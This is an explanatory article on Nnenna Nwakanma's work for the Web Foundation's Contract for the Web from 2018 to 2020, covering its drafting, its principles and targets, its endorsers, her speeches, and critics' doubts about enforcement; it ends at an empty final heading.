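# Nnenna Nwakanma's advocacy for the Contract for the Web, 2018 to 2020

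## What the Contract for the Web asked for and how it was written, 2018 to 2019

The Contract for the Web is a voluntary agreement on how governments, companies and citizens should treat the web. It has nine principles, three for each group, with 76 more specific clauses under them. The World Wide Web Foundation, a non-profit, announced the principles in Lisbon in November 2018 and launched the full text in Berlin in November 2019. Anyone from a government to a single web user can publicly endorse the Contract, but doing so creates no legally enforceable duty. Nnenna Nwakanma, a Nigerian digital rights advocate on the foundation's staff, took part in the drafting and promoted the Contract, especially in Africa.

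### The foundation and Nwakanma's posts

Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web in 1989, set up the foundation in 2009. ITWeb reported that its mission was to establish the open web as a public good and a basic right.

Nwakanma's background was in the free software movement. She co-founded the Free Software and Open Source Foundation for Africa, and in the Web Foundation's *Nnenna Nwakanma on the Web in Africa* (2015) she traced its origins to a 2002 meeting in Addis Ababa. According to the Web Foundation's (2013) notice of her appointment, she also sat on the board of the Open Source Initiative and worked with the African Development Bank and on the Africa Information Society Initiative, a United Nations programme. She joined the Web Foundation as Regional Coordinator for Africa on 1 November 2013. *Nnenna joins World Wide Web Foundation* (Nweke, 2013) reported that she would work from Abidjan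 on affordable access and on a campaign for human rights online. In 2016 she led TechMousso, the Web Foundation's first project on gender data (CCCB, *Nnenna Nwakanma*). Her biography in Gal Talks Tech's *Nnenna Nwakanma* (2019) mentions more than 15 years of work "with" the United Nations system, which could mean employment, consultancy or partnership.

Nwakanma held two posts at the Web Foundation during the Contract campaign. The Gal Talks Tech interview of 6 June 2019 introduced her as interim policy director. On 22 July the Web Foundation (2019) announced that Emily Sharpe, until then a privacy manager at Facebook, would take over the policy job in September and that Nwakanma would stay in the leadership team. TechCabal's *A Contract for the Web* (2019) called her the foundation's "chief web advocate for Africa" on 26 November, so her title most likely changed between 22 July and that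 date.

### From Lisbon to Berlin

Berners-Lee announced the nine principles on 5 November 2018 at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. More than 50 organisations backed them from the start, including the French government, Google, Facebook and the digital rights group Access Now, according to Contract for the Web's *Join us and fight #ForTheWeb* (2018). Each principle was one line long, followed by a line of explanation, and Meyer (2018), in *Google and Facebook Join Tim Berners-Lee's 'Contract for the Web'*, called the Contract "light on details". Signatories promised to uphold the principles and to help write a fuller version. The foundation meant to publish that version in May 2019, when it expected half the world to be online.

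That date slipped in stages. At the end of January, Web Foundation's *Building a Contract for the Web* (2019) put completion around six months away. The working groups began meeting only in February, about three months before the original deadline. In May they were still preparing their recommendations, according to Web Foundation's *Weaving the Contract for the Web* (2019), and in July the foundation moved the launch to the end of the year.

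A core group steered the process. In January it had eight members: the foundation, Google, the VPN company AnchorFree, the petition site Change.org, a group of young leaders called The NewNow, the African policy group CIPESA, and the governments of France and Germany. The membership changed, and the question-and-answer page of the campaign's website, Contract for the Web, lists ten members, including Microsoft, Wikimedia and the campaign group Avaaz but not Change.org. The site's *Core Group* page lists 19 people, five of whom worked for the foundation, including Nwakanma and the chair, José M. Alonso.

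CIPESA, based in Uganda, works on internet policy in East and Southern Africa. It was the only African organisation in the core group and remained a member from the first membership list to the last. Lillian Nalwoga and Wairagala Wakabi represented it.

Below the core group, five working groups turned the principles into commitments on access, openness, privacy and data rights, "positive tech" and public action. Eighty of the 200 or more organisations that had backed the principles volunteered. Contract for the Web's *Working groups kick off* (2019) puts the membership at about 50% civil society, 35% companies and 15% governments. Over 35% of members were women and just over 30% came from the Global South. Contract for the Web's *Groups* describes a limit the foundation had set, under which no working group should draw more than 70% of its members from one sector, one gender or one half of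 the world. The combined membership was therefore close to the limit for the Global North, although most of the people still offline live in the South.

Nwakanma co-chaired the Openness group, which wrote the clauses for Principle 2, on keeping the internet available. Contract for the Web's *WG B* lists the group's members, who included Wakabi, John Walubengo of the Kenya ICT Action Network, two Microsoft employees and officials from France and Germany. Chairs had influence over the text because they set the agenda, led the calls and, where members could not agree, took decisions by majority in consultation with the core group. Her part in the Contract therefore went beyond promoting it, although the published documents do not credit any single clause to her.

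The foundation published a first draft on 22 July and opened a survey that ran until 8 September. In that day's Contract for the Web (2019) update, it stressed that it had not asked the participants to support or oppose the draft. More than 600 people from over 70 countries replied to the survey. The foundation reported on the Contract for the Web (2019) site that they gave every clause an average above 4 out of 5. The respondents were self-selected, 68% were men, and nearly half answered as private individuals, so the scores are weak evidence of wider public opinion.

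The comments changed the text. Respondents wanted it to include the words "misinformation" and "disinformation", and the drafters added them under Principles 2 and 6. A clause on cutting taxes and import duties on telecoms equipment got the lowest score, 4.18, and government representatives asked for room to set their own tax policy. The drafters deleted the tax cuts and left a general commitment to fiscal policies that encourage investment. In May the Openness group was also discussing taxes that governments design to restrict internet use, but neither the draft nor the final text has a clause against them.

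The foundation reported that it had refused requests to weaken the wording on gender. A comparison with the July draft of the Contract for the Web (2019) only partly supports this. The draft had clauses on access and digital literacy for women and "marginalized gender identities"; the final version replaced that phrase with "other systematically excluded groups".

The core group had approved the final text by 4 November. Berners-Lee launched it at the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy that does not make rules. The foundation had planned the launch for 26 November, but *Web inventor Berners-Lee launches plan to stop internet abuse* (2019), an AFP report in The Express Tribune, dates it to Monday, 25 November.

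### The nine principles

The published text, Contract for the Web (2019), has 34 clauses for governments, 29 for companies and 13 for citizens. The table lists each principle with its most concrete commitments.

| Principle | Most concrete commitments |
|---|---|
| **Governments will** | |
| 1. Ensure everyone can connect to the internet | Meet targets for price, coverage and skills; have operators share towers and ducts; fund networks in underserved areas |
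| 2. Keep all of the internet available, all of the time | Document what shutdowns cost the economy; allow appeal and judicial review of official take-down requests; support independent agencies that stop access providers from discriminating between services |
| 3. Respect and protect people's fundamental online privacy and data rights | Pass data protection laws with rights to see, correct, erase and move personal data; put official demands for private messages under an independent judicial authority |
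| **Companies will** | |
| 4. Make the internet affordable and accessible to everyone | Publish their investment in network speed and reliability; adopt net neutrality guidelines; design data plans for women and excluded groups |
| 5. Respect and protect people's privacy and personal data to build online trust | Give each account a privacy control panel; let users take their data elsewhere; make impact assessments available to regulators |
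| 6. Develop technologies that support the best in humanity and challenge the worst | Report regularly on human rights and on the risks of their products; publish figures on workforce diversity; offer terms of service in local languages |
| **Citizens will** | |
| 7. Be creators and collaborators on the web | Use open licences; write or translate content in local minority languages |
| 8. Build strong communities that respect civil discourse and human dignity | Refuse to spread intimate material without consent; stand up for excluded groups under attack |
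| 9. Fight for the web | Warn others of threats to the open web; press politicians and companies to comply with the Contract |

Seven of these headings kept their 2018 wording, but the two on privacy changed. Common Dreams' *'Magna Carta for the Web'* (2018) reprinted the earlier version, in which governments were to "respect people's fundamental right to privacy" and companies were to "respect consumers' privacy and personal data". By July 2019 both had to "respect and protect". This asks more of governments, which can respect privacy by leaving people alone but have to pass and enforce laws to protect them from others. The government heading also added "data rights", and the company heading replaced "consumers" with "people", which includes those who use a service without paying or whose data a company gets from someone else. The government heading was narrowed in one respect, to "online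 privacy", although the first clause beneath it still refers to a fundamental right to privacy in the public and private sectors.

The clauses under those headings changed again between July and November, giving companies somewhat more freedom. Under the draft, companies were to collect only the data necessary for "the service requested by the user". Under the final text, they may collect what is necessary for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", which they specify themselves. In return, they accepted a limit on reusing data for anything incompatible with those purposes. This is close to the language of the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, which the annex lists as a reference. The draft had also put consent first and allowed other legal grounds for processing data "when reasonable". The final text allows any appropriate legal basis, and its strict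 conditions on consent apply where consent is the basis.

### What anyone could check

Only three of the 76 clauses contain a number, and all three fall on governments.

The Contract's best-known target is that 1GB of mobile data should cost no more than 2% of average monthly income by 2025. In a country where that average is $200, the limit is $4. Anyone can check whether a country meets the target using an operator's price list and national income figures. Because the target is based on average income, a government could meet it with a price of $4 even though someone earning $50 a month would spend 8% of their income on the same gigabyte.

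The second target is for broadband to be available to at least 90% of citizens by 2030, with half of the remaining gap closed by 2025. A country that starts at 50% is 40 points short, so it would have to reach 70% by 2025. The July draft loosely defined broadband as speeds high enough to use and deliver new content and services. The final text doesn't define it, so a government could count a slow connection. "Available" also means only that a person could get a connection, not that they have one. The third target is for at least 70% of adults and of young people over ten to have information technology skills by 2025, but the drafters also did not settle which skills count.

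Many clauses without a numerical target can still be checked. A user can see whether an account has a privacy control panel, and a lawyer can see whether the law allows an appeal against a take-down order. Other clauses depend on judgement. No one could audit whether a company supports "the best in humanity", since people disagree about what that is. The clauses under Principle 6 avoid this problem by asking for reports, consultation and training, so a company could do all of this and keep selling a harmful product.

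Nwakanma's group worked on Principle 2, whose heading calls for all of the internet to be available all of the time. But the clauses under it commit governments only to "minimize" the disruptions they cause and to keep any restriction necessary, proportionate and consistent with human rights law. A government that orders a shutdown will usually maintain that it was necessary. Yet the annex on openness quotes a 2015 joint declaration by international human rights bodies, which says that communications "kill switches" can "never be justified under human rights law". If the drafters had put that statement in the clauses, even one shutdown would clearly have breached the contract.

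### Endorsers, and which governments were among them

The clearest account of what endorsing involved is an email that Juan Ortiz Freuler of the foundation sent to one of the working groups on 4 November 2019. It is reproduced in W3C's *Endorse the Contract for the Web and participate in its launch!* (2019), on a mailing list of the web's main standards body. Endorsers agreed to support the initiative, promote its aims and uphold its principles and clauses, and they had to show progress to "remain a named endorser". Ivan Herman, who forwarded the email to colleagues at the standards body, favoured signing and thought that being early would earn "some browny points". In its Contract for the Web (2019) update of 20 December, the foundation repeated that endorsers must demonstrate action and promised to announce in the new year how it would measure this, so the first thousand or so organisations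 signed before being told what the measure would be.

Published counts of endorsers differ widely, mostly because they measure different things. Until November 2019, organisations were endorsing the nine principles. Over 50 had done so in November 2018, over 200 by January 2019, and more than 115 civil society groups and 250 companies by July. The foundation then asked everyone to sign again for the full text, which restarted the count, so the lower figure in November does not show that backers withdrew. The new count was over 160 organisations at the launch and over 1,100 from more than 50 countries by 20 December. Individuals were counted separately, with over 9,000 in December. News reports added some confusion. For example, IAPP's *Companies support Berners-Lee's 'contract for the web'* gave "nearly 60 companies" at Lisbon, where the foundation had counted organisations of every sort,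 including a government.

Press accounts also disagree about which governments signed the Contract. Techgist Africa's *Google, Facebook, Twitter & Others Backs Tim Berners-Lee Contract for the Web* (2019) lists Ghana, Germany and France. Innovation Village's *Father of the Web Tim Berners-Lee Releases Plan to Save the Internet* lists France and Germany but not Ghana.

The foundation's own statements were narrower. Its launch notice on the Contract for the Web (2019) site said that all three governments had signed up to the nine founding principles of 2018, but named no government among the endorsers of the full text. In Berlin, where the German economy minister had just introduced him, Berners-Lee said that a number of governments, including Germany's, were committed to "continued engagement", which is less than signing, according to the transcript in Internet Governance Forum's *Launch Of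 The Contract For The Web* (2019). In its December update, the foundation listed Ghana among the Contract's backers, the only government it named. The list was a selection, so other governments may have backed the Contract too, but the campaign was short of governments and would probably have named France or Germany if either had.

Most likely, Ghana endorsed the final text in 2019 without having had a seat in the core group, while France and Germany signed the principles and helped write the rest but did not endorse the final text that year. Nigeria, Nwakanma's own country, had not endorsed it at the launch either, and she urged its government to do so in TechCabal on 26 November.

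## Nwakanma's case for the Contract in speeches, interviews and writing

Only two recorded statements by Nwakanma up to the end of 2020 are about the Contract itself, and both date from around 26 November 2019, the day after the launch. She made one on a panel in Berlin and the other to the technology site TechCabal. Her other speeches, interviews and writing dealt with wider matters, such as the price of data, internet shutdowns and women's place in technology, but they bear on the Contract because her case for it rested on ideas she had been putting forward for years.

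### Before the Contract

Nwakanma spoke at the opening of the Global Conference on Cyberspace in The Hague on 16 April 2015, more than three years before the Contract existed. Her speech, *All of the people, all of the Internet, all of the time* (2015), ends with the slogan in its title. "All of the people" is close to Principle 1, under which governments ensure that everyone can connect. The rest almost matches Principle 2, "Keep all of the internet available, all of the time". No source says that the drafters took the wording from her. She already worked for the foundation in 2015, so she may have been using a phrase common there.

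Her main concern in the speech was the price of internet access. Almost 60% of the world's people were offline in 2014, and she called high prices the primary barrier, one that affected women, the poor and rural people most. She rejected zero-rating as "not sustainable". Under zero-rating, an operator lets customers use a few chosen services without paying for the data. She also named people in prison for what they had said online and called on Turkey, Gambia, Russia and China to stop blocking platforms.

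She listed 12 tests that any government surveillance measure should pass, including necessity, proportionality and public oversight. The list closely follows the International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance, which the Contract for the Web's privacy annex also cites. She left out one of those principles, oversight by a competent judicial authority, which the Contract includes.

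She also asked the audience to support a "Global Magna Carta project" that Berners-Lee was about to launch. Common Dreams later called the Contract a "Magna Carta for the Web", but the shared phrase is not evidence that the Contract grew out of that project.

Nwakanma gave another keynote in Accra on World Press Freedom Day, 3 May 2018, six months before the Lisbon announcement. In *Keeping Power in Check* (2018), she described the foundation's work as keeping the web open and safe and making broadband affordable.

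### Lagos and the June interview, 2019

Berners-Lee visited Lagos on 13 March 2019, at the end of a 30-hour tour of Geneva, London and Lagos for the web's thirtieth anniversary. He more likely presented the Contract at an anniversary meetup than at the Women's Technology Empowerment Centre, a non-profit that trains girls and women. Technext (2019) reported that he spoke about it at the centre, but the centre's press release, W.TEC (2019), does not mention the Contract. According to the release, he told the girls they could apply science and technology to society's problems and would have to enjoy the subject to excel at it. A tweet reproduced by Technext places the speech on the Contract at the meetup, and BusinessDay interviewed him about it after an event in the Ikoyi district. He told the newspaper that there was "no simple solution" because governments, companies and individuals all had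 roles to play.

Nwakanma spoke to the girls at the centre and posted her words on Twitter. She told them that, having met Berners-Lee, they were "bound by excellence, integrity and hardwork" and could not abandon school, get pregnant "before time" or post nude photos. She added the campaign's hashtag, #ForTheWeb, but she was giving personal advice, not arguing for the Contract. She emphasised the girls' duty not to post intimate photos, whereas Principle 8 of the Contract is about other people's duty not to spread them without consent.

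Nwakanma's interview with Gal Talks Tech, published on 6 June 2019, does not name the Contract, although she was co-chairing the group that drafted its commitments on internet shutdowns. She said the hardest part of her job was getting governments and decision makers to accept the web as a public good and a basic right. Whenever a government shut down the internet, she felt that "a full year of my work" had gone. The campaign had the same difficulty with governments, few of which endorsed the Contract.

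She also set out REACT, a policy framework the foundation used, and applied it to women in technology. The letters stand for:

- **Rights:** women have a right to a place in technology, and nobody is doing them a favour by admitting them.
- **Education:** women need the skills to use the opportunities that technology offers.
- **Access:** connections have to be affordable and meaningful.
- **Content:** the web needs material that responds to women's needs.
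- **Targets:** having "a few women in a few places" is not enough, so institutions should set goals for equality and work towards them.

Nwakanma ranked leadership as the most important skill for women in the field, followed by business and communication, because the major hurdles "are not technological, they are human". Twenty years earlier she would have put coding first.

### The Berlin panel of 26 November 2019

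Nwakanma made her fullest case for the Contract at a session on inclusion and the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' development aims for 2030. The main source is the Internet Governance Forum's *High Level Panel on Internet Governance, SDG's and Inclusion* (2019), whose live captioning may contain errors. She said the Contract had launched "yesterday", which supports the AFP report's date of 25 November.

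The moderator, Grace Githaiga of the Kenya ICT Action Network, asked how women, young people and other marginalised groups were affected and how they were being included. Nwakanma began by citing German chancellor Angela Merkel's remark that the greatest value of the internet was freedom. She argued that a connection brings freedom only if it is good enough to use, which requires enough data at an affordable price, adequate speed, frequent and uninterrupted access, and a capable device. She therefore disputed the common statement that half the world was online.

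She then said that such a connection would free people from "digital inexistence", financial exclusion, bad governance, the lack of a voice, hunger, poverty and illegal immigration. She also listed "digital colonialism", by which she meant that marginalised people give up their data to get a connection, "selling your digital souls just to get connected".

Nwakanma ended this argument with the Contract. She said that each of its nine principles had action points, and that "once we take them on and really begin to work on them", the unconnected half of the world would gain meaningful connectivity and, with it, freedom.

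The claim was conditional, and she did not explain what would make governments and companies act or who would pay. Houlin Zhao, head of the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations telecommunications agency, had just told the same panel that his agency had put the cost of connecting the next 1.5 billion people by 2020 at $450 billion. The World Bank had told him it did not have the money, and people in the industry had said the real figure was three times as high.

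The argument is also partly circular. Later in the session, Nwakanma asked how anyone could have meaningful connectivity without freedom of speech. If meaningful connectivity requires free speech, then connectivity cannot be what first creates free speech. The two may strengthen each other where people already have some of both. But in a country that jails its critics, a faster or cheaper connection would not give anyone a safe way to speak until the government changed its conduct.

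### Whether the Contract's commitments would bring those freedoms

The Contract covers Nwakanma's conditions for a meaningful connection unevenly. Its price target is based on average income, whereas she described the limit as 2% of the mean salary, which would probably allow a higher price where many people earn no salary. The Contract sets no minimum speed, and governments promise only to minimise the interruptions they cause. No clause deals with the price or supply of devices, although she pointed out how little people can do with a basic phone.

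The commitments fit best with freedom from digital non-existence. Nwakanma did not define the term, but it presumably means being absent from the online world. Governments promise to fund networks in underserved areas, and companies promise to support community networks, which local people build and run themselves. Nwakanma told the panel that the target should be "100% across the country", while the Contract's broadband target is 90% of citizens by 2030. A government could meet the Contract's target and still leave out the most remote tenth of the population. She saw a similar problem in official statistics. "You need to get out of the city," she said, complaining that experts measure access in a major city and a minister then announces 90% mobile penetration.

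The Contract addresses digital colonialism only in part. Governments promise data protection laws, and companies promise to collect no more data than their stated purposes require and to promote business models that collect less. But no clause rules out giving people a connection in return for their data. When consent is the legal basis for using data, it has to be "freely given", and a regulator could decide that someone with no other way to get online had not consented freely. A company could avoid that question by relying on a different legal basis. The working group on access was discussing zero-rating in May 2019, according to the Web Foundation, but the final clauses do not mention it. They address unequal treatment of services more generally, with governments promising to support agencies that stop access providers from discriminating "unreasonably" and companies promising to adopt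 net neutrality guidelines.

The Contract's clearest gap is financial exclusion. Nwakanma wanted people to be able to send and receive money, but none of the 76 clauses deals with payments, bank accounts or mobile money. Online payments require a connection, but people may also need identity papers and a provider willing to open an account for them.

The Contract has many more clauses that address bad governance and the lack of a voice, including protection for free expression and assembly online and limits on official access to private messages. These clauses would help people criticise a government, but most depend on that government to carry them out, and they cannot make it respond to the criticism.

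Nwakanma said less about how connectivity would reduce poverty. She asked why someone earning $100 a month would spend $20 on a gigabyte without being able to explain how it would bring the family out of poverty. That price is ten times the Contract's limit, which would be $2 at an average monthly income of $100. She was also asking whether people would find anything useful online, which a lower price alone would not ensure. Content is part of REACT, which she presented again in Berlin, and under the Contract, governments are to support local content and citizens are to translate material into minority languages. She did not explain the reference to illegal immigration. She may have been thinking of remote work, since she later told the panel that a good connection let her work from West Africa with colleagues abroad and that she had "no intention to migrate".

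When she presented REACT, Nwakanma said that connectivity was a right and "not a luxury", and that digital education should be mandatory "even for Government". The Contract has a target for the public's digital skills but none for officials. Digital Watch's *High-level session on inclusion* (2019) confirms her main points and gives her title as Chief Web Advocate. It also reports that she counted affordable electricity as part of the right to connectivity, but in the transcript she only asked how anyone could have meaningful connectivity without electricity.

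Her other contributions in Berlin were on wider matters. She told the panel about a trip through five West African countries to ask women in technology what held them back. She named access to finance first, but then said that women entrepreneurs needed "Champions", experienced people who would guide them, even more than money. Although the Contract has no clause on libraries, she spoke at a separate session about how they could extend internet access to remote communities, according to Petuchovaite's *Digital inclusion* (2019).

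### The appeal to Nigeria

Nwakanma's only recorded appeal to a particular government to endorse the Contract was to Nigeria's, in a comment to TechCabal. She said that, given Nigeria's leadership in Africa, she expected its laws to be forward-looking, encourage innovation and comply with international human rights, and that the government "should show its leadership by endorsing the Contract". She appealed to Nigeria's standing and did not claim that endorsement would bring it money or investment.

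TechCabal quoted Nwakanma in an article criticising what Nigerians commonly called the social media bill, which was then before the National Assembly. Her published quotation does not mention the bill, but her remark about human rights fits the dispute. Paradigm Initiative's *Londa Droits Numériques et Inclusion en Afrique Rapport* (2021) gives the bill's formal subject as protection from falsehood and manipulation on the internet. The bill would have let the government restrict access to internet services and decide whether information citizens shared online was false. According to TechCabal, law enforcement agencies could have ordered shutdowns "at their whim", and the bill's main aim was to protect officials from criticism. The National Assembly held a public hearing on the bill in March 2020.

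A government could hardly have used these powers freely while keeping to Principle 2, which requires restrictions to be necessary and proportionate. The Contract's clause on limiting misinformation and disinformation only commits governments to fund research and join discussions about future regulation, and any resulting rules must meet human rights standards. Supporters of the bill could have cited that clause, but it would have given them little help. If the government had endorsed the Contract, the bill's opponents could therefore have cited its commitments against the bill, though they could not have enforced them.

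Nigeria was also far from the Contract's broadband target. BusinessDay reported in March 2019 that the Nigerian regulator put broadband penetration at 32.34%, and in November TechCabal reported that availability was below 40% and confined to urban areas. Starting from 32.34%, Nigeria would have had to reach about 61% by 2025 to halve the gap to 90%. This comparison is rough and may exaggerate the shortfall, because penetration usually means subscriptions as a share of the population, while the Contract's target is for availability. TechCabal also reported mobile phone penetration of over 80%, more than twice its broadband figure. Nwakanma had this sort of difference in mind when she criticised ministers for announcing high mobile penetration as though that were enough.

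The evidence on prices is weaker. TechCabal wrote that data in Nigeria was not affordable compared with similar African economies, but gave no price. Data can be expensive by regional standards and still cost less than 2% of average income, so the article does not establish whether Nigeria met the target. BusinessDay also gave no price per gigabyte, and attributed the growth of broadband partly to falling data costs. TechCabal saw "no path" to the Contract's target for digital skills, with nearly 13 million children out of school.

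### "Because I am involved!"

Nwakanma's essay "Because I am involved!" appeared the same month in Mosene and Kettemann's *Many Worlds Many Nets Many Visions* (2019), a collection of short pieces for the Berlin forum. The essay is about *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, a United Nations panel's June report on how governments, companies and civil society could cooperate on digital policy. It does not mention the Contract. Nwakanma had taken part in the panel's consultations in Europe, in Africa and online, and was "a bit underwhelmed" by the result.

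Her main doubt was whether the new process for digital cooperation would last. She pointed to the Digital Solidarity Fund, which was meant to finance technology in poorer countries and had "died", and to NetMundial, an internet governance initiative that began with a conference in Brazil in 2014 and "went cold". She thought the main problem was getting people to cooperate, not the technology, and had told Gal Talks Tech much the same in June. She also found no acknowledgement of geopolitical tensions in the report, and suspected that the powers that dominate trade, finance and arms would dominate digital cooperation too.

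She also said the Internet Governance Forum had too little money, "not much teeth to bite" and no ability to make decisions and carry them out. Still, she saw no better option and described the outcome as "collective dissatisfaction". In the next essay in the collection, Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, took a harder line and called for consequences for those who violate human rights online.

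Several of these criticisms also fit the Contract, though Nwakanma did not apply them to it. The foundation launched it at the forum she considered toothless, and its text provides no budget to carry it out and no body to rule on breaches. Her question about survival also applies, since the Contract was another new process that depended on its backers' continued interest. She did find some hope in the panel's references to multilateralism and to participants "holding each other accountable", which she thought might finally make governments "passionate" about cooperation. The Contract took a modest step toward such accountability by requiring its endorsers to show progress.

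Nwakanma found the panel's report disappointing, but the working group she co-chaired took a more favourable view of it. The Contract's annex on openness recommends considering the panel's proposals for making internet governance more effective. Nwakanma may have thought that these proposals were still better than nothing.

### The record for 2020

No statement by Nwakanma on the Contract is known from 2020, in English or French. The lack of French statements is notable because she speaks French, had been based in Abidjan, in French-speaking Côte d'Ivoire, and could have drawn on the campaign's official French text, Contract for the Web's *Contrat pour le Web*. She may have promoted the Contract at meetings or in private conversations with officials that left no public record. The foundation was still campaigning in October, when a speech published by the Web Foundation (2020) showed Berners-Lee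 urging Europeans to recognise internet access as a human right and to support the Contract.

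## Reception, the objection that the Contract was voluntary, and what followed

Most of the Contract's endorsers joined in the first month. The day after the launch, Gizmodo reported that 500 organisations had endorsed it. The count was 1,100 after the first month and only a little over 1,400 a year later, according to the Web Foundation's *2020 Annual Report*.

Some of the welcome was conditional. Access Now had taken part in the project, but its executive director, Brett Solomon, said that reform would require "real commitment and concrete action", especially from governments and companies, as quoted by Common Dreams. Critics doubted that the action would follow. They criticized the Contract or Berners-Lee, not Nwakanma.

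### No means of enforcement

In *A Contract to remedy the web* (2018), the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, said that enforcing the principles would be much harder than agreeing on "a list of good intentions". The full text of the Contract appeared a year later.

Kevin Townsend, an information security journalist, took this further in SecurityWeek's *The Hidden Danger in Berners-Lee's Contract for the Web*. He argued that a company could endorse the Contract in public and ignore it in private without penalty. Users would then believe that the company was protecting their privacy when it wasn't, and this "false sense of security" could leave them worse off than if it had promised nothing. That harm depends on users knowing about endorsements and relying on them, and Townsend gave no evidence that they did.

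His main examples were Google and Facebook, which had broken binding privacy laws, in the view of regulators and security researchers. In July 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission had fined Facebook $5 billion for deceptive statements about privacy settings. Binding law doesn't guarantee good conduct either, but the commission could investigate and fine Facebook, and the foundation had no such powers.

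The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit behind Wikipedia, had the same doubt, although it belonged to the core group that drafted the Contract and said it supported the clauses. In December it told Telecoms Tech News (2019) that it had not signed "as of yet" because it still had open questions about how enforcement would work. This is stronger evidence of a gap in enforcement than outside criticism, since Wikimedia took part in the negotiations and wanted the project to succeed.

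The foundation did have one sanction: Sharpe (2019), in *What's next in our fight for the #WebWeWant*, wrote that it would remove endorsers who failed to make "serious progress". She did not define serious progress or say who would judge it or how long endorsers had. In *The Contract for the Web*, the writer of the blog Pixel Envy used the word "contract" only "very loosely" because removal was the sole punishment. The writer also looked up a dozen unfamiliar companies on the list and found that one's website redirected visitors to adware, which suggests that the foundation did little vetting.

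Removal could embarrass a well-known company, but the foundation would also lose one of its most prominent backers. The foundation reported no removals in its first-anniversary update, its annual report for 2020 or its overview of priorities for 2022.

SecurityWeek asked the Contract's organisers to respond to Townsend's concerns and had received no answer when it published. The campaign's website, Contract for the Web, does address the question of authority, stating that the principles rest on existing human rights law and on frameworks that governments have already endorsed, and that the foundation would work to get them into United Nations forums and national laws. Sharpe said the foundation would rely on regulators to enforce existing laws that served the Contract's goals, and that campaigners could use the text to put pressure on governments and companies.

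This reply works better for governments than for companies. Human rights treaties bind the states that ratify them, so a government that shuts down the internet may be breaking a legal duty whether or not it has endorsed the Contract. The treaties don't bind companies directly, so the Contract would gain legal force over them only once a parliament had passed a law, which the foundation could not make it do.

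Berners-Lee suggested in an interview with the Associated Press (2019) that international lenders could also apply pressure, by offering lower interest rates to countries that let information flow freely on their networks. The Contract has no clause about this, and he did not name a lender willing to try it.

Governments could also move towards the Contract's goals without endorsing it. In 2020 Nigeria's communications ministry approved a national broadband plan that aimed for 70% penetration by 2025, above the roughly 61% that the Contract would have implied. But the Web Foundation linked the plan to recommendations from the Nigerian coalition of its Alliance for Affordable Internet, a separate programme, without mentioning the Contract.

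### Google and Facebook as backers

The week before the launch, Amnesty International published a report that called Google's and Facebook's business models "inherently incompatible with the right to privacy", as quoted by SecurityWeek. Both companies backed the Contract, and the Associated Press listed them among the foundation's funders and partners. The foundation's top donors, though, were the Swedish, Canadian and US governments and the Ford and Omidyar foundations.

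Many critics found the combination hard to accept. Gizmodo called the Contract "extremely optimistic" for imagining peaceful coexistence with the two companies. A commenter on the Contract's launch post endorsed the idea but feared a "paper tiger" that would mainly generate goodwill for companies that made their money from personal data. Butterick blamed Berners-Lee personally in *Please go away, Tim Berners-Lee*. He argued that large companies had already captured the web's main standards body under Berners-Lee's leadership, and was astonished that Berners-Lee now promoted himself as "the restorer of the web's virtue". Pixel Envy didn't fully share that cynicism, but expected no change in how advertising companies behaved.

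Berners-Lee told the Associated Press that "having them in the room is really important". He said that both companies had approached the foundation, and that without the technology companies the Contract would have had less clout and the drafters would have missed useful insights.

That is a good reason to consult Google and Facebook, but a weaker reason to advertise them as backers, because the foundation could have heard their views without associating its name with theirs. Their presence may also have weakened the Contract, since Google sat in the core group that approved the final text, which gave companies more freedom over personal data than the July draft had. No published record shows that Google asked for the change.

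### Platform power and regulation

Terry Flew, a professor of communication at Queensland University of Technology, called the Contract "deeply conservative" in an essay for The Conversation, which the media law blog Inforrm republished. He argued that most people now reach online content through a few platforms, that this concentration causes many of the web's problems, and that the Contract fails to address it. In his reading, the Contract relies on civic morality and corporate ethics instead of law, treats governments as the main threat, and leaves much of the work to citizens.

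The Contract's clauses contradict part of this. Under Principle 3, governments promise that independent, well-resourced regulators will strongly enforce data protection laws, including through administrative penalties. They also promise independent audits and mandatory public registers of agreements to share or buy data for profiling. Flew welcomed the privacy commitments but wrote as though governments' role were limited to matters such as infrastructure, access and data security. Citizens don't have most of the responsibility either, since they have the fewest clauses of the three groups.

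His criticism was more accurate on platform power. Principle 2 commits governments to enforce competition law "at all layers of the network", promote interoperability and fund research on consolidation. Interoperability could make it easier to leave a dominant service, because people could still reach their contacts from a rival one. But the Contract named no platform and proposed no limits on mergers and no break-ups. Berners-Lee, its best-known promoter, had earlier gone further, favouring breaking up the largest companies if rivals could not compete, according to the Elcano Royal Institute.

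Flew was also largely right about hate speech and advertising. No clause commits governments to passing hate speech laws or companies to giving up business models that depend on personal data. Flew compared the Contract unfavourably with the work of Australia's competition regulator, which was then examining digital platforms, and counted more than 50 public inquiries into platform power worldwide.

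He went further and called the Contract a barrier to dealing with the web's problems, arguing that companies might use modest improvements in hiring or privacy settings to avoid serious regulation. He did not show that any government had held back from regulating for this reason. A regulator could equally have quoted Principle 3 to a company that had endorsed it but was lobbying against a privacy law.

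Marietje Schaake's call for enforcement, in the collection by Mosene and Kettemann, does not name the Contract but applies to it as well.

### The accountability plan of November 2020

The plan for measuring endorsers' progress, promised for the new year, came only on 10 November 2020, after what Web Foundation's *What's next for the Contract for the Web* (2020) described as time for reflection during the Covid-19 pandemic. It had three parts:

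- **A public platform** on which endorsers would report their progress, so that anyone could see how companies such as Facebook, Google, Amazon and Twitter "stack up against each other".
- **A collection of best practices**, such as readable privacy notices and laws that promote gender equality online, to encourage a "race to the top".
- **A Tech Policy Design Lab**, in which citizens, officials and companies would work out solutions to specific problems in workshops.

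The platform came closest to answering Townsend and Wikimedia. It could not have punished anyone, but it would have made the Contract harder to endorse and then ignore, provided someone checked what the companies reported about themselves. The foundation apparently never built it. The Web Foundation's *Working together for the web we want* (2022) lists the Contract, best practices and the Lab among that year's priorities, but not the platform.

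At an anniversary event on 17 November 2020, the foundation showcased four projects by endorsers as best practices (Contract for the Web, 2020). They were Access Now's campaign against internet shutdowns, CIPESA's tool for tracking how African governments respond to disinformation, a Brazilian institute's work on women in internet governance, and a University of Toronto laboratory's campaign for digital inclusion. None of the four endorsers was a technology company. The shutdown campaign dated from 2016, so the Contract can't have prompted it. Only the Toronto laboratory was reported to have used the Contract as a framework for its work.

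### The Lab and women's safety online

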